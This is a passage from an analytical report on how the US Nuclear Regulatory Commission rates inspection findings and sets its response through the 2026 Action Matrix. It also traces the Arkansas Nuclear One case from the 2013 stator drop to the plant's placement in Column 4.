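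Averaging has the odd consequence that meeting an additional criterion can lower a finding's rating. A fault that meets a single Level III criterion and has a high effect would be Yellow. If the same fault also meets a Level I criterion because it is hard to observe, the average falls to Level II and the finding becomes White. King argues that this rightly gives credit for the difficulty of discovering the fault. But the levels are ranks, not measurements, so there is no particular reason why a III and a I should average to a II.

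The staff tested the matrix on 35 findings, including every 2024 finding rated with the tools the matrix would replace. It matched the old tools' colour in all but two. In both exceptions, a plant had left the backup power for its security equipment broken for more than a year. The finding was Yellow at one plant, where the outside power failed and security lost electricity for several hours, and Green at the other, where an inspector found the fault before anything happened.

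The new matrix rates both findings White. The fault scored Level III for affecting more than three-quarters of the perimeter, Level III for lasting over a year and Level II for being visible to people with access to the site or its records. The average is 2.67, which rounds to Level III, and the effect on the defences was medium. This is an improvement because the two licensees had done equally poor work and differed only in luck.

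The rest of the test is weaker evidence. Agreement with the old tools shows that the matrix would not change many ratings, but the staff wanted to replace those tools because they gave inconsistent results. The NRC judges objectivity by whether different people reach the same result from the same facts, and King reports no trial in which several inspectors rated the same finding independently.

The commissioners never voted on the merits of the proposal. *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (Safford, 2026) recorded on 11 June that the commissioners had let the staff withdraw it, because they had decided that changes to the rating procedures no longer need their approval. The staff only have to inform the commissioners before putting changes into effect, so they could still adopt the matrix after the withdrawal. The staff reissued the security procedures on 9 July, but the overview's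 revision history mentions only the new test for minor deficiencies, not the matrix.

### Appendix M: when no procedure fits

When a finding does not suit any of the standard procedures, the NRC uses Appendix M, *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, last issued in October 2024. It covers all seven cornerstones. Staff may use it if another procedure refers them to it, or if they conclude that no other procedure suits the finding, for example because the available information cannot support a reliable estimate. In the second case, the review panel must agree at a planning meeting.

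NRC staff may not use Appendix M to replace a colour from another procedure that seems too high or too low. The colour stands, and managers who want a different response must ask for a departure from the Action Matrix. This keeps the judgement of how serious a finding is separate from the decision about how to respond. Without the ban, a manager who disliked a result could look for a method that gave a better one. Staff could still get around the ban, because the most uncertain cases are both where they have the best argument for using Appendix M and where people are most likely to disagree about the colour.

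Staff start by ruling out colours with a rough estimate based on fairly pessimistic assumptions, such as giving operators little credit for repairing the fault. If the result is still Green, the evaluation ends. A marked-up draft of the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* shows that this step used to be a "bounding" (worst-case) evaluation. The current version calls for reasonable caution instead, and the first estimate need not be numerical. The draft also deletes an older condition that let staff use Appendix M when other methods could not give an answer within 90 days.

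If the finding might be worse than Green, staff consider seven factors:

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Did the fault weaken the layers of protection, or make them depend on each other? |
| Safety margin | How much spare capacity remained? |
| Extent of condition | Did the same fault affect other equipment? |
| Degree of degradation | How badly did it affect the equipment or programme? |
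| Exposure time | How long did it last? |
| Recovery actions | Could staff have restored the function? |
| Additional circumstances | Does anything else bear clearly on safety? |

Suppose a licensee has sealed 40 cable openings with a material that nobody has tested in hot steam, and no model contains a failure rate for it. A cautious first estimate, assuming every seal would fail, rules out Red but not Yellow. Laboratory tests then show the material softens but mostly holds. The fault affected many rooms and lasted three years, and operators could not have repaired the seals during an accident. The staff might propose White because the seals kept much of their strength, or Yellow because of the fault's extent and duration.

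Appendix M gives no weights for making that choice. Inspectors, risk analysts and engineers combine the factors by judgement, fill in a one-page table for managers, and send it to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, which decides the colour. The NRC asks staff to consider whether other decision-makers would reasonably take the same additional circumstances into account. This test is sensible, but it does not specify how far any factor should move the result. The first step is therefore the most solid part of the method, since it limits the range of possible colours before the judgement begins.

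### Whether a White means the same everywhere

The NRC expects staff to apply its verbal definitions of the colours in all the procedures. A White, for example, means that the licensee still meets the cornerstone's objectives with minimal loss of safety margin. According to the 2021 basis document, the NRC built some of the procedures on its staff's expert judgement and accepted them as starting points to improve with experience. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) states that the aim for security is to spot declining performance early enough to increase oversight before performance becomes unacceptable.

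These arguments are about the response. On this view, a White for sirens and a White for a pump are equal because both plants need about the same amount of extra attention. That is a reasonable basis for a common scale, and probably the only one available when the harms are so different, but the two findings still clearly differ in risk in several ways.

The White band is much narrower for partial siren outages than for reactor safety, where it covers a tenfold range of risk. If the share of sirens out of service is multiplied by the number of days, White starts at the equivalent of about 22 days without any sirens and Yellow at 36, so the worst White outage is less than twice as bad as the mildest. A licensee can therefore move from White to Yellow through a much smaller decline in its sirens than in its pumps.

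The sirens' rating also does not depend on how safe the reactor is. At a plant exactly at the NRC's goal for large early releases, 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of such a release during the 111 days in the constructed case is about 3 in a million. At a plant a hundred times safer, it is about 3 in 100 million, but both plants get a White. The same hundredfold difference could change the rating of a pump finding by two colours.

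The worst possible rating also differs. It is Yellow in both the proposed security matrix and the tables for faults in emergency preparedness, so a licensee could not get a Red from either, however badly it performed.

The NRC has changed the thresholds over the years, partly to make them more consistent across cornerstones. Its *Change Notice 03-007* (2003) allowed a White rating for findings about the most important emergency planning functions, to align them better with other cornerstones. In 2015 the NRC added an example about recommending unnecessary evacuations, after a difficult enforcement case. The radiation changes of August 2026 followed an executive order. The agency cited experience, consistency and policy as reasons for these changes, but no new comparison with the risk of core damage.

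The meaning of a White finding can therefore change in one cornerstone while staying the same in another. Such changes also make trends harder to interpret. The staff found that part of the long decline in findings rated above Green came from changed security thresholds. Because the commissioners gave up their vote on the rating procedures, the staff can make more such changes without their approval.

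## Setting the NRC's response with the Action Matrix

After the NRC assigns colours to a plant's findings and indicators, it uses the Action Matrix to decide how to respond. Before the ROP, senior managers met to judge plants and choose a response. Now, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), they meet to confirm that the actions chosen under the matrix were adequate. The designers wanted the NRC to reassess a plant whenever new evidence arrived, so a plant can change columns in the matrix at any time of year.

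### The matrix in force since May 2026

The table below summarises the version of the Action Matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on 14 May. An "input" is a finding or indicator that counts towards the column. The numbers 95001 to 95003 are supplemental inspection procedures.

| Column | Entry | Inspection | Who meets the licensee | Regulatory action | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
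| 1. Licensee response | All inputs Green, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline | No special meeting | None | None needed |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White input | Baseline and 95001 | Branch chief or division director | Supplemental inspection only | Pass 95001 |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Baseline and 95002 | Regional administrator | Supplemental inspection only | Pass 95002 |
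| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | More than one Yellow, or one Red | Baseline and 95003 | Executive director for operations or a deputy | Letter confirming the licensee's commitments; possibly a demand for information or an order | Pass 95003 and meet the commitments |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC judges overall performance unacceptable | Set by the separate shutdown process | Executive director or a deputy, and the commissioners | Order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence; the plant may not operate | Restart through the shutdown process |
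| Separate process for shut-down plants | Plant is shut down with serious performance problems or after a significant event | Baseline and supplemental where practicable, plus a restart checklist | Regional administrator or executive director | Letter or order that makes restart depend on NRC approval | The NRC authorises restart and an oversight panel sets the date of return to the matrix |

In Column 2, inspectors review the licensee's analysis of what went wrong and its plan to fix it. In Column 3, they also check independently how far the problem extends and whether a weak safety culture contributed to it. In Column 4, they examine the full breadth of the licensee's problems and assess its safety culture themselves. The NRC also expects the licensee to have outsiders assess its safety culture, and to explain its plans to the commissioners, normally within six months. Inspectors may look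 at some areas before the licensee finishes its analysis, so that the NRC can decide early whether the plant should keep running.

The colours determine a plant's column only up to Column 4, so no number of Yellow or Red findings puts it in Column 5. To place a plant there, the NRC has to conclude that it lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public. Its examples of grounds for this conclusion include repeated serious violations and managers who keep failing to stop known problems from recurring. The NRC expects a plant to go through Column 4 first but does not require this. Within Column 4, the only regulatory action the NRC must take is issuing the letter of commitments.

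The matrix therefore makes mild responses the easiest to predict and a shutdown the hardest. This is defensible, because no list of colours could cover every way a licensee might become unfit to run a reactor. But a company in Column 4 cannot tell from the matrix how close it is to a shutdown order, and the industry made much the same complaint about the Watch List.

NRC managers also decide whether to move a shut-down plant to the separate process, where a panel oversees it until restart. If two licensees voluntarily shut down plants in Column 4 to deal with their problems, the NRC could move one plant to that process and leave the other in Column 4. A plant in that process is not necessarily worse than one in Column 4, and NRC managers review every quarter whether it belongs in Column 5.

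### How the rules differ from those of 2024

The October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* had more routes into the higher columns. Three White inputs at the same time put a plant in Column 3 if they fell in the same cornerstone or the same strategic performance area, such as reactor safety. A cornerstone with three Whites or one Yellow was "degraded", and two degraded cornerstones meant Column 4. The following constructed cases compare the two editions:

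| Inputs open at the same time | 2024 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| One White finding that the licensee identified | Column 2 | Column 1 |
| One White finding that the NRC identified | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| Three White indicators in mitigating systems | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| Three White indicators in each of two cornerstones | Column 4 | Column 2 |
| One Yellow and one White, both open for a year and a half | Column 4 | Column 3 |
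| Two Yellows | Column 4 | Column 4 |
| One Red | Column 4 | Column 4 |

Six Whites could once bring the same response as a Red. Now no number of Whites takes a plant beyond Column 2.

The main changes come from a June 2025 staff paper, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045; Gavrilas, 2025). The paper proposed that the NRC stop adding up Whites and give licensees credit for White findings they identify themselves. Gavrilas was then the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official.

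The 2026 edition goes further than that proposal in how it treats a long-standing Yellow. Under the 2024 rules, a Yellow that stayed open for more than five quarters alongside a White led to Column 4. Gavrilas described the entry criteria for Column 4 as multiple Yellows or one Red and wrote that they would not change. The 2026 edition leaves out the rule on long-standing problems, although a paragraph on quarterly reviews still refers to it. A licensee that takes years to resolve a Yellow now stays in Column 3, and after three years the commissioners may invite it to a meeting.

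### Credit for finding one's own problems

Suppose a mechanic at the hypothetical plant from the earlier sections notices that the pump procedure lacks a step and reports it before anyone tests the pump. If the NRC rates the finding White, the plant now stays in Column 1, whereas it would move to Column 2 if a failed test had revealed the problem.

Gavrilas argued that this encourages licensees to find and fix faults before the equipment is needed in an accident. The NRC still checks the repair, but as one of the samples in its problem-resolution inspections, which takes less effort than a supplemental inspection. Gavrilas estimated that licensees had identified about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024. The figure is approximate because inspection reports did not always make clear who had identified the problem.

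The staff paper also gave three arguments against the change: licensees already have a duty to look for faults, the NRC and licensees may argue over who found a problem first, and a decline could stay hidden if some Whites no longer count. Gavrilas thought the last risk was low because in ten years no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites. But that evidence concerns the boundary between Columns 2 and 3, while the credit mostly affects the one between Columns 1 and 2.

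The matrix also sets no limit on the credit. A licensee with five White findings that it identified itself would still be in Column 1, although five in a year would suggest poor work, even by a licensee that was good at finding its own faults.

An older form of credit is much stricter. The NRC leaves an "old design issue" of any colour out of the matrix if the licensee found it through a voluntary effort, was unlikely to have found it through recent routine checks, corrects it within a reasonable time, and has no current failing of the same kind. A licensee can get the new credit for a current failing, but only if the finding is White. The new credit does not cover performance indicators, so a White scram rate still leads to Column 2.

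All five NRC commissioners approved the credit. In their decision of 26 January 2026, they told the staff to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly. Since 18 May, staff have also been able to give credit when plant workers discover a problem through a good questioning attitude. This rewards alertness but leaves more room for argument about whether a worker found the problem or the equipment made it obvious.

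### Why several Whites no longer add up

Gavrilas's main argument for the other change was that each White finding has a particular level of significance and should bring its own response. Several Greens have never added up to a White, so on this view several Whites should not add up to a Yellow. When there are several Whites, inspectors can already do more work in a Column 2 inspection, and if the Whites fall in one cornerstone, the licensee must look for common causes.

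The comparison with Greens is weak for findings with a risk figure. A Green finding may add almost no risk, but a White one adds more than 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency. If the risks are additive, three White findings could add anything from 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would be White as a single finding, to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which would be Yellow. The old rule treated both cases like a Yellow, but the new rule doesn't treat either that way. Adding the risk figures would be more accurate than either rule, but White findings about sirens or security have no such figures.

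The change also means the NRC can no longer use the matrix to combine Whites. It had relied on the matrix to combine colours when unrelated deficiencies overlapped, because analysts rate each one separately.

Gavrilas also pointed out that no plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that this might mean the rule was working. Licensees may have fixed their problems early because they knew a third White would bring a deeper inspection. The record fits both views, since it cannot show how licensees would have behaved without the rule. The NRC also made the rule more lenient in December 2015 by raising the number of Whites needed to degrade a single cornerstone from two to three.

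If no plant had triggered the rule in ten years, the NRC had spent no inspection hours on it, which weakens the efficiency argument for removing it. Removal would save little unless plants started to collect more Whites, and then the savings would come from spending fewer inspection hours at the plants that had got worse.

*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* described the change as premature. Marzano expected the credit for self-identified findings to reduce the number of Whites, so three Whites might then be a good sign that performance had really declined. He also expected changes to how minor issues are screened, and wanted the commissioners to consider the effects of all these changes together.

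Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported the change, arguing that the ROP "was not designed to be a predictive program". He relied on resident inspectors and problem-resolution inspections to notice a decline. Wright (2025), in *SECY-25-0045*, and Weaver also approved. The vote was three to two, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) and the commissioners' comments.

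Marzano's concern proved justified. Two months after the decision, the commissioners approved the stricter test for what counts as a finding and cut the baseline hours of the resident inspectors and the problem-resolution team that Nieh had relied on. The January decision required the staff to show with data that the NRC could still catch declining performance as early as possible after any cuts. But the data on accumulated Whites came from years with more inspection and a lower bar for findings.

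### When an input starts and stops counting

A White, Yellow or Red finding affects the plant's column only once the NRC has made the rating final and told the licensee. The finding then counts retroactively from the start of the quarter in which the inspection that identified it ended. For most inspections, that is the quarter of the exit meeting, where inspectors present their results to the licensee. If inspectors report a possible White finding in May and the NRC confirms it in August, the finding counts from 1 April. It continues to count while the licensee appeals.

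This prevents a licensee from benefiting from a long dispute over the colour. Indicators also count from the first day of the quarter they cover.

The NRC does not count the same failure twice when it produces both a finding and a White, Yellow or Red indicator. Staff recalculate the indicator without that failure. The constructed reactor with 4 scrams in 8,000 critical hours had a White rate of 3.5. If one of those scrams resulted from a deficiency that the NRC separately rated White, the rate without it is 2.6, which is Green, so only the finding counts. With 5 scrams, the rate without that one would be 3.5, which is still White, so both would count.

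Because White inputs are no longer added together, this rule matters mostly for Yellows. A Yellow finding and a Yellow safety-system index with the same cause put a plant in Column 3. If the causes were separate, the plant would be in Column 4. The rule does not apply between two indicators, so a single failure that turns both Yellow counts as two inputs.

### A closed finding that still leads to Column 4

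In one example in the NRC's manual, a plant enters Column 4 because of a Yellow finding it has already dealt with. The version below uses the manual's events and quarters, but the exact days are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The plant is in Column 3 with an open Yellow finding about a pump |
| 15 February | The licensee passes the supplemental inspection and the pump finding closes |
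| 20 March | At the exit meeting of another inspection, inspectors report a possible finding about a diesel generator |
| 20 June | The NRC makes the diesel finding final as Yellow |

The diesel finding starts in March, so it counts from 1 January, when the pump finding was still open. The plant therefore had two Yellows at once and belongs in Column 4 from that date, although nobody could have known this until June. It now needs the deepest supplemental inspection, even though it passed the earlier one for the pump.

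The manual's table shows the plant in Column 3 until June. But a plant with no other open inputs would have returned to Column 1, the best column, in February under the general rule on closing findings. In that case, the plant would go straight from Column 1 to Column 4.

The result depends heavily on the date of the exit meeting. If the meeting had taken place on 1 April instead of 20 March, the diesel finding would have counted only from the second quarter, the two Yellows would not have overlapped, and the plant would have entered Column 3. The diesel's condition and the risk it added would have been the same. Rounding to the start of the quarter keeps the records simple, but here a difference of twelve days determines whether the licensee must meet with the commissioners and have outsiders assess its culture.

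Counting from the inspection rather than the final rating makes sense, because slow analysis could otherwise keep problems that existed at the same time from being counted together. Rounding back to the start of the quarter has no such justification. The NRC could count from the date of the exit meeting instead, which would avoid overlaps caused only by rounding.

### Leaving a column

A plant stays in its column until it passes the supplemental inspection for that column, even if its indicators recover first. Suppose the scram rate turns White in the second quarter and returns to Green in the third because old scrams drop out of the calculation. The NRC then opens a "parallel" White finding to take the indicator's place. If the licensee passes the inspection in the fourth quarter, the plant returns to Column 1 after the NRC issues its report and letter, effective from the date of the exit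 meeting.

If a plant moves to a higher column while it waits, it must pass that column's inspection. If it does not meet all of the inspection's objectives, the finding stays open and the inspectors return. Before a revision in May 2023, findings had to stay in the matrix for at least four quarters. Now a licensee that quickly understands and addresses its problem can leave sooner, which gives it a reason to prepare well for the inspection.

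A licensee can pass the inspection before it has fixed the problem, because inspectors may accept a plan that it has not yet carried out. If an indicator remains White after the inspection, the NRC still publishes it as White but stops counting it, so a plant in Column 1 can have a White indicator. If the indicator later worsens to Yellow, the plant moves to Column 3.

The rules for leaving Column 4 are stricter. After the inspection, the NRC sends the licensee a confirmatory action letter listing the improvements the licensee has promised. The findings may close at this point, but the plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that the licensee has met the letter's criteria. The NRC does this because real improvement at such a plant usually takes longer than several quarters. It looks for signs such as steady progress in the weak areas and no new events with similar causes.

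The NRC wants these commitments to be as clear and objective as possible. This matters because the plant's exit from Column 4 now depends on the letter rather than the colours. For up to two years after the plant leaves, the regional office may continue some measures from Columns 3 and 4, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection. Arkansas Nuclear One, the subject of the next section, left Column 4 through such a letter.

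### Departing from the matrix

Sometimes the matrix calls for a response that does not suit the case, for instance because the rating procedure was not designed for a particular type of finding. The NRC can then approve a deviation to make the response stronger or weaker, but a deviation cannot change the plant's column.

When a regional office proposes an alternative to the normal response, it writes a memorandum describing the problems, both responses and its reasons. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the headquarters office for reactors, must agree, and the executive director for operations must approve. The executive director then informs the commissioners. After telling the licensee, the NRC publishes the memorandum, except for any sensitive security information. Staff must also examine whether the case calls for a change in the rules.

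These requirements make a deviation harder to obtain than a favourable judgement was under the old system. They also keep the record accurate, because the public can see both the plant's column and the NRC's reason for treating the plant differently.

Gavrilas suggested that the NRC could use deviations for plants with many Whites. The NRC could then still do a deeper inspection, but the regional office would have to ask for it and persuade two senior officials. A licensee with a third White can no longer predict whether it will get the deeper inspection, which was automatic under the old rule.

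### Cross-cutting themes

The number of Green findings a plant has does not affect its place in the matrix. The NRC looks for patterns among these findings using the three cross-cutting areas that inspectors assign to findings: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns.

Twice a year, the regional office counts the findings at each site over the previous 12 months. It records a "theme" if at least 20 are in human performance or at least 12 are in problem resolution. For freedom to raise concerns, a single finding over 18 months is enough if the problem affected more than one person. The NRC also records a theme if it has penalised the licensee for discriminating against a worker who raised concerns, or has warned it about conditions that discourage workers from speaking up.

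The NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue" if the same theme appears in three consecutive reviews, or normally four if the theme is freedom to raise concerns. It may then ask the licensee for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of its safety culture, but the issue does not move the plant to another column of the Action Matrix.

Until May 2026, inspectors also assigned each finding to one of 23 narrower causes, and six findings with the same cause made a theme. Gavrilas proposed dropping the narrower causes because several often fitted the same finding, and inspectors and licensees spent much time debating which to choose. The commissioners approved the change by three votes to two. Crowell opposed it because he valued the programme's early signs of decline. Wright thought the programme was still too subjective and wanted staff to explore objective ways to evaluate safety culture. Nieh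 warned against this because the NRC has few specialists in behaviour and organisations.

The thresholds are high. Gavrilas reported that since 2015 sites had reached the thresholds for the broad areas 12 times and those for the narrower causes six times. The NRC had opened only two cross-cutting issues. The criteria used before 2015, which required only four findings with the same cause, would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting only one review.

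Gavrilas took these figures to show that licensees usually correct such weaknesses without NRC intervention. The figures might also mean that the thresholds are too high to reveal most weaknesses, as some inspectors believed. An earlier NRC study, which Gavrilas cited, found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor. This association does not prove that the weakness caused the decline, but it suggests that the pattern of Green findings contains useful information that the columns leave out, which supports keeping some form of count. However, the NRC's 2014 review had reached a less favourable conclusion about its earlier flags.

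The new test for minor issues will make themes even rarer. Before the change, NRC staff told a public meeting that many findings then rated Green might become minor. Suppose a site has 24 human-performance findings a year, and the new test makes a quarter of them minor. The count falls to 18 and the theme disappears, even though the site's work has not improved. In January the commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds, but the May edition keeps them at 20 and 12.

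### Why some violations need separate enforcement

The colours measure how serious a deficiency was for safety or security, but they are a poor measure of deliberate wrongdoing or obstruction. If a worker falsifies the record of a pump test and the pump works, the increase in core damage frequency is zero. The falsification still matters because the NRC checks only samples of the licensee's work and needs to trust the rest of the records.

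The NRC therefore uses traditional enforcement for violations that are wilful, interfere with its work, or cause actual harm. Harm needs separate treatment because a finding's colour usually reflects the risk a fault created, and the outcome may be much better or worse than expected. The NRC ranks these violations from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV.

If the violation also involves an underlying performance deficiency, the NRC can give that deficiency a colour and count it in the matrix. Otherwise, the violation does not affect the plant's column in the matrix. The falsified record might lead to a penalty for the deception and a separate finding about the pump test.

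The NRC can still respond with a follow-up inspection after one violation at Level I or II, or two at Level III within 12 months. Three violations at Level IV, which is less serious, are enough if they are of the same type, such as wilful violations. The NRC also considers these violations in its annual review, when it chooses among the actions that a column allows.

Because the two systems are separate, a low risk estimate does not excuse dishonesty. But a plant could also have a record of wilful violations and remain in Column 1, the best column, so anyone who wants to judge a licensee's honesty has to look at its enforcement record as well.

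### Ninety of 95 reactors in the best column

The NRC's annual results for the last three years, all under the old rules, were as follows:

| Year assessed | Reactors | Column 1 | Column 2 | Columns 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 94 | 88 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 | 94 | 85 | 9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

The figures come from NRC announcements (NRC, 2024, 2025, 2026). *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) lists the Column 2 reactors for 2025 as Hope Creek, South Texas Project Unit 2, V.C. Summer and the two at Watts Bar. The 90 reactors in Column 1 include Palisades in Michigan, which had returned to operational status but not yet restarted.

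The NRC told Congress that its latest assessments indicate all operating plants continue to run safely. The long decline in scrams and accident precursors supports this, because those events do not depend on how the NRC defines its columns. Gavrilas counted only two plants entering Column 3 since 2016, which is also consistent with a fleet that has few serious problems.

But a category that contains 95% of reactors does little to distinguish between them. A plant with no findings and one with 15 Green findings are both in Column 1. The study of cross-cutting themes suggests that such differences can matter, since plants with many similar findings were more likely to decline.

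A plant's place in Column 1 is also weak evidence that it has no hidden faults, because plants usually leave that column after something has visibly gone wrong. Gavrilas reviewed the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% became apparent on their own or came from inspections after events, reviews of licensees' event reports, or resident inspectors' samples of known problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation protection. By this breakdown, the NRC's other planned inspections of reactor safety produced no findings worse than Green in those ten years, though they may still prevent serious problems by catching small ones.

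The fleet has probably become safer, and the columns are probably too coarse to show much about the plants that remain in Column 1, the best one. That coarseness is acceptable if the NRC uses the columns only to decide where to send additional inspectors, but it is a problem if the NRC also uses the number of plants in Column 1 as a reason to inspect all of them less.

The evidence for 2025 was also thinner than usual. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the NRC rated itself red on baseline inspection completion because of the government shutdown late that year. Aird expects the rating to recover in 2026.

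The next annual results, due by mid-March 2027, will be hard to compare with these. If licensees still identify about a fifth of White findings themselves, some plants that would have been in Column 2 will appear in Column 1, so Column 1 could grow even if no plant has improved. Having three or more Whites also no longer puts a plant in Column 3.

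## Following one case from accident to clearance: Arkansas Nuclear One

Entergy runs Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant in Russellville, Arkansas. Between 2013 and 2018 the plant went through almost every step of the ROP: an accident, two disputed ratings, Column 4, the deepest supplemental inspection and a return to Column 1. The NRC has since changed some of the rules it applied in this case, so we can also use the case to test the May 2026 criteria.

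### The accident and the deficiency behind it

On 31 March 2013, while Unit 1 was shut down for maintenance, contractors were using a temporary lifting rig to move the stator, the stationary part of the main generator, out of the turbine building. The rig collapsed, and the 525-ton stator fell about 30 feet into a train bay that the two units share. The accident killed one person and injured eight.

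Unit 1 lost outside power for six days and relied on its emergency diesel generators. The fall also pulled out the cables of a backup diesel that could serve either unit. Unit 2 was at full power when the vibration tripped a coolant pump, and the reactor shut down automatically. Water from a broken fire main then caused an electrical fault that cut off outside power to one of Unit 2's two safety trains. The emergency diesels worked at both units.

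In its letter with the preliminary ratings, *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2014), the NRC identified the performance deficiency as Entergy's failure to follow its own lifting procedure. The procedure required a proper review of the rig's design and a test at 125% of the load. Entergy did not adequately review the contractor's calculation, and nobody tested the rig. One part of the rig's north tower was the wrong size. The NRC also concluded that Entergy had supervised its contractors poorly, a point that Entergy's own investigation had not addressed.

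### How Unit 1 went from Red to Yellow

The deficiency had caused the event, so the analysts treated the event as certain and estimated the chance that it would lead to core damage. The death and injuries did not affect this figure, which covers only the risk to the reactor.

| Estimate | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, preliminary, 24 March 2014 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, Red | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, Yellow |
| Entergy, at the conference of 1 May | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, White | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, White |
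| NRC, final, 23 June | 6 × 10⁻⁵, Yellow | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, Yellow |

About 97% of the preliminary estimate for Unit 1 came from the possibility that the diesels failed and nobody restored them. The colour then depended on whether workers could bring in outside power before the cooling water boiled down to the top of the core. The NRC assumed that the water would take 96 hours to reach that level and that outside power would take six days to restore.

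Entergy argued that the core would stay covered for 115 hours and pointed out that workers had set up a temporary power connection in 4.4 days, or about 106 hours. That was about nine hours early by Entergy's estimate, but would have been about ten hours too late by the NRC's first estimate.

The NRC's final letter, *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014), used the 115 hours, which lowered the estimate to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, still Red. The agency then put the chance of recovering power at 90%, which lowered the estimate to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Entergy had claimed 97%, but the NRC expected fewer people, worse conditions and more stress in a real blackout.

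The remaining disagreement, between a 10% and a 3% chance of failure, was more than threefold, but it did not decide the colour. Even if all the remaining risk had fallen in proportion, Entergy's figure would have given about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still Yellow. To reach White, Entergy also needed separate credit for a pump that could have added water to the reactor. The NRC refused that credit because the pump would have needed temporary cables from an outside source too, so it was not really an independent backup.

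For Unit 2, Entergy described three ways to restore power. The NRC's model already included one, and the NRC judged that another would make little difference. The third relied on the damaged backup diesel, which operators would probably have wanted to check first. Counting this option in the slower accidents would have lowered the risk estimate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still Yellow. This calculation supports the colour better than the alternative runs did in the V.C. Summer case, because it tested an assumption that the licensee disputed.

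According to Brown's *Feds say Entergy's Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight*, the final ratings moved both units from Column 1 to Column 3. If the NRC had kept the Red rating, Unit 1 would have entered Column 4 then, about eight months earlier than it did.

### A second Yellow from the flood barriers

Water from the fire main had leaked past worn hatch seals and a partly open drain valve into a pump room that was supposed to be watertight. Inspectors followed up and found both units poorly protected against floods. Cable conduits and pipes lacked seals, and drains could carry floodwater into Unit 1's auxiliary building, which houses safety equipment. Most of the faults dated from the plant's construction.

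The NRC could not calculate a reliable risk figure because nobody knew how often an extreme flood would occur. Entergy's best estimate was that water would rise above ground level at the site once in about 870,000 years, with an upper bound of once in about 69,000 years. The NRC replied in *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015) that experts did not consider such extrapolations credible much beyond 10,000 years. It therefore rated the finding using the qualitative criteria in Appendix M.

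The two sides also disagreed about what workers could do during a flood. Entergy gave two ways of supplying the steam generators with cooling water, and put the chance that both would fail at 5%. After the conference, inspectors checked these plans at the plant:

| Plan | Entergy's case | What the NRC concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in a portable diesel pump | Takes one hour, based on a walkthrough on dry ground | Could take more than seven hours, partly because the access road would be under water; 37% chance of failure at Unit 1 and 85% at Unit 2 |
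| Use the plant's service water system | Enough pressure to supply the steam generators | Pressure at Unit 2 might be too low, and operators at Unit 1 would have too little time; failure almost certain at both |

These checks improved the rating more than further modelling could have, because Entergy's 5% figure depended on physical details that nobody had tested, such as the height of a road and the pressure in a pipe.

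Entergy argued for Green at Unit 1 and White at Unit 2, but on 22 January 2015 the NRC rated the finding Yellow for both. The case for Yellow was strong at Unit 2, where the risk from burst pipes inside the plant was enough by itself. It was weaker at Unit 1, where a trial calculation by the NRC using Entergy's upper-bound flood frequency gave White. The NRC chose Yellow for Unit 1 mainly because the flood frequency was so uncertain and because Entergy had no long-term plan for keeping enough water in the reactor or controlling pressure in the containment building.

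That was a defensible judgement about a poorly understood danger, but it had large consequences. If the flooding finding had been White, Unit 1 would have stayed in Column 3, at least at first.

### Column 4 and the large inspection

On 4 March 2015 the NRC placed both units in Column 4. Each had a Yellow finding in the initiating events cornerstone and another in mitigating systems. Unit 2 had also reported a White scram indicator for two quarters of 2014, but this did not affect its column. A security finding from June 2014 seems not to have affected it either. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Security-Related Greater Than Green Finding* (2014) describes that finding only as worse than Green, but it was probably White, because a second Yellow open at the same time would already have put the units in Column 4.

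The NRC let both reactors keep running, and in July 2015 it again judged their continued operation acceptable. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported that the plant had the worst rating in the country. It quoted the site's vice president, Jeremy Browning, as saying that a study had found the safety culture sufficient for safe operation. The NRC had not yet finished evaluating that study.

The main inspection began only after Entergy declared itself ready in January 2016. A team of 27 inspectors from all four regions and headquarters carried it out between 25 January and 26 February, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016). If each inspector worked 40 hours a week for those five weeks, the inspection took very roughly 5,400 hours. A typical site with two reactors at the time received about 2,000 hours of routine inspection a year.

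The team concluded that the plant was operating safely and that Entergy understood why the plant's performance had declined. The two main causes were poorly managed staff cuts and the behaviour of the plant's leaders. Entergy had cut staff across its plants in 2007 and 2013 without accounting for Arkansas Nuclear One's two different reactor designs. The plant then did less preventive maintenance, and its backlogs grew. Between 2012 and 2014, an unexpected number of experienced people left.

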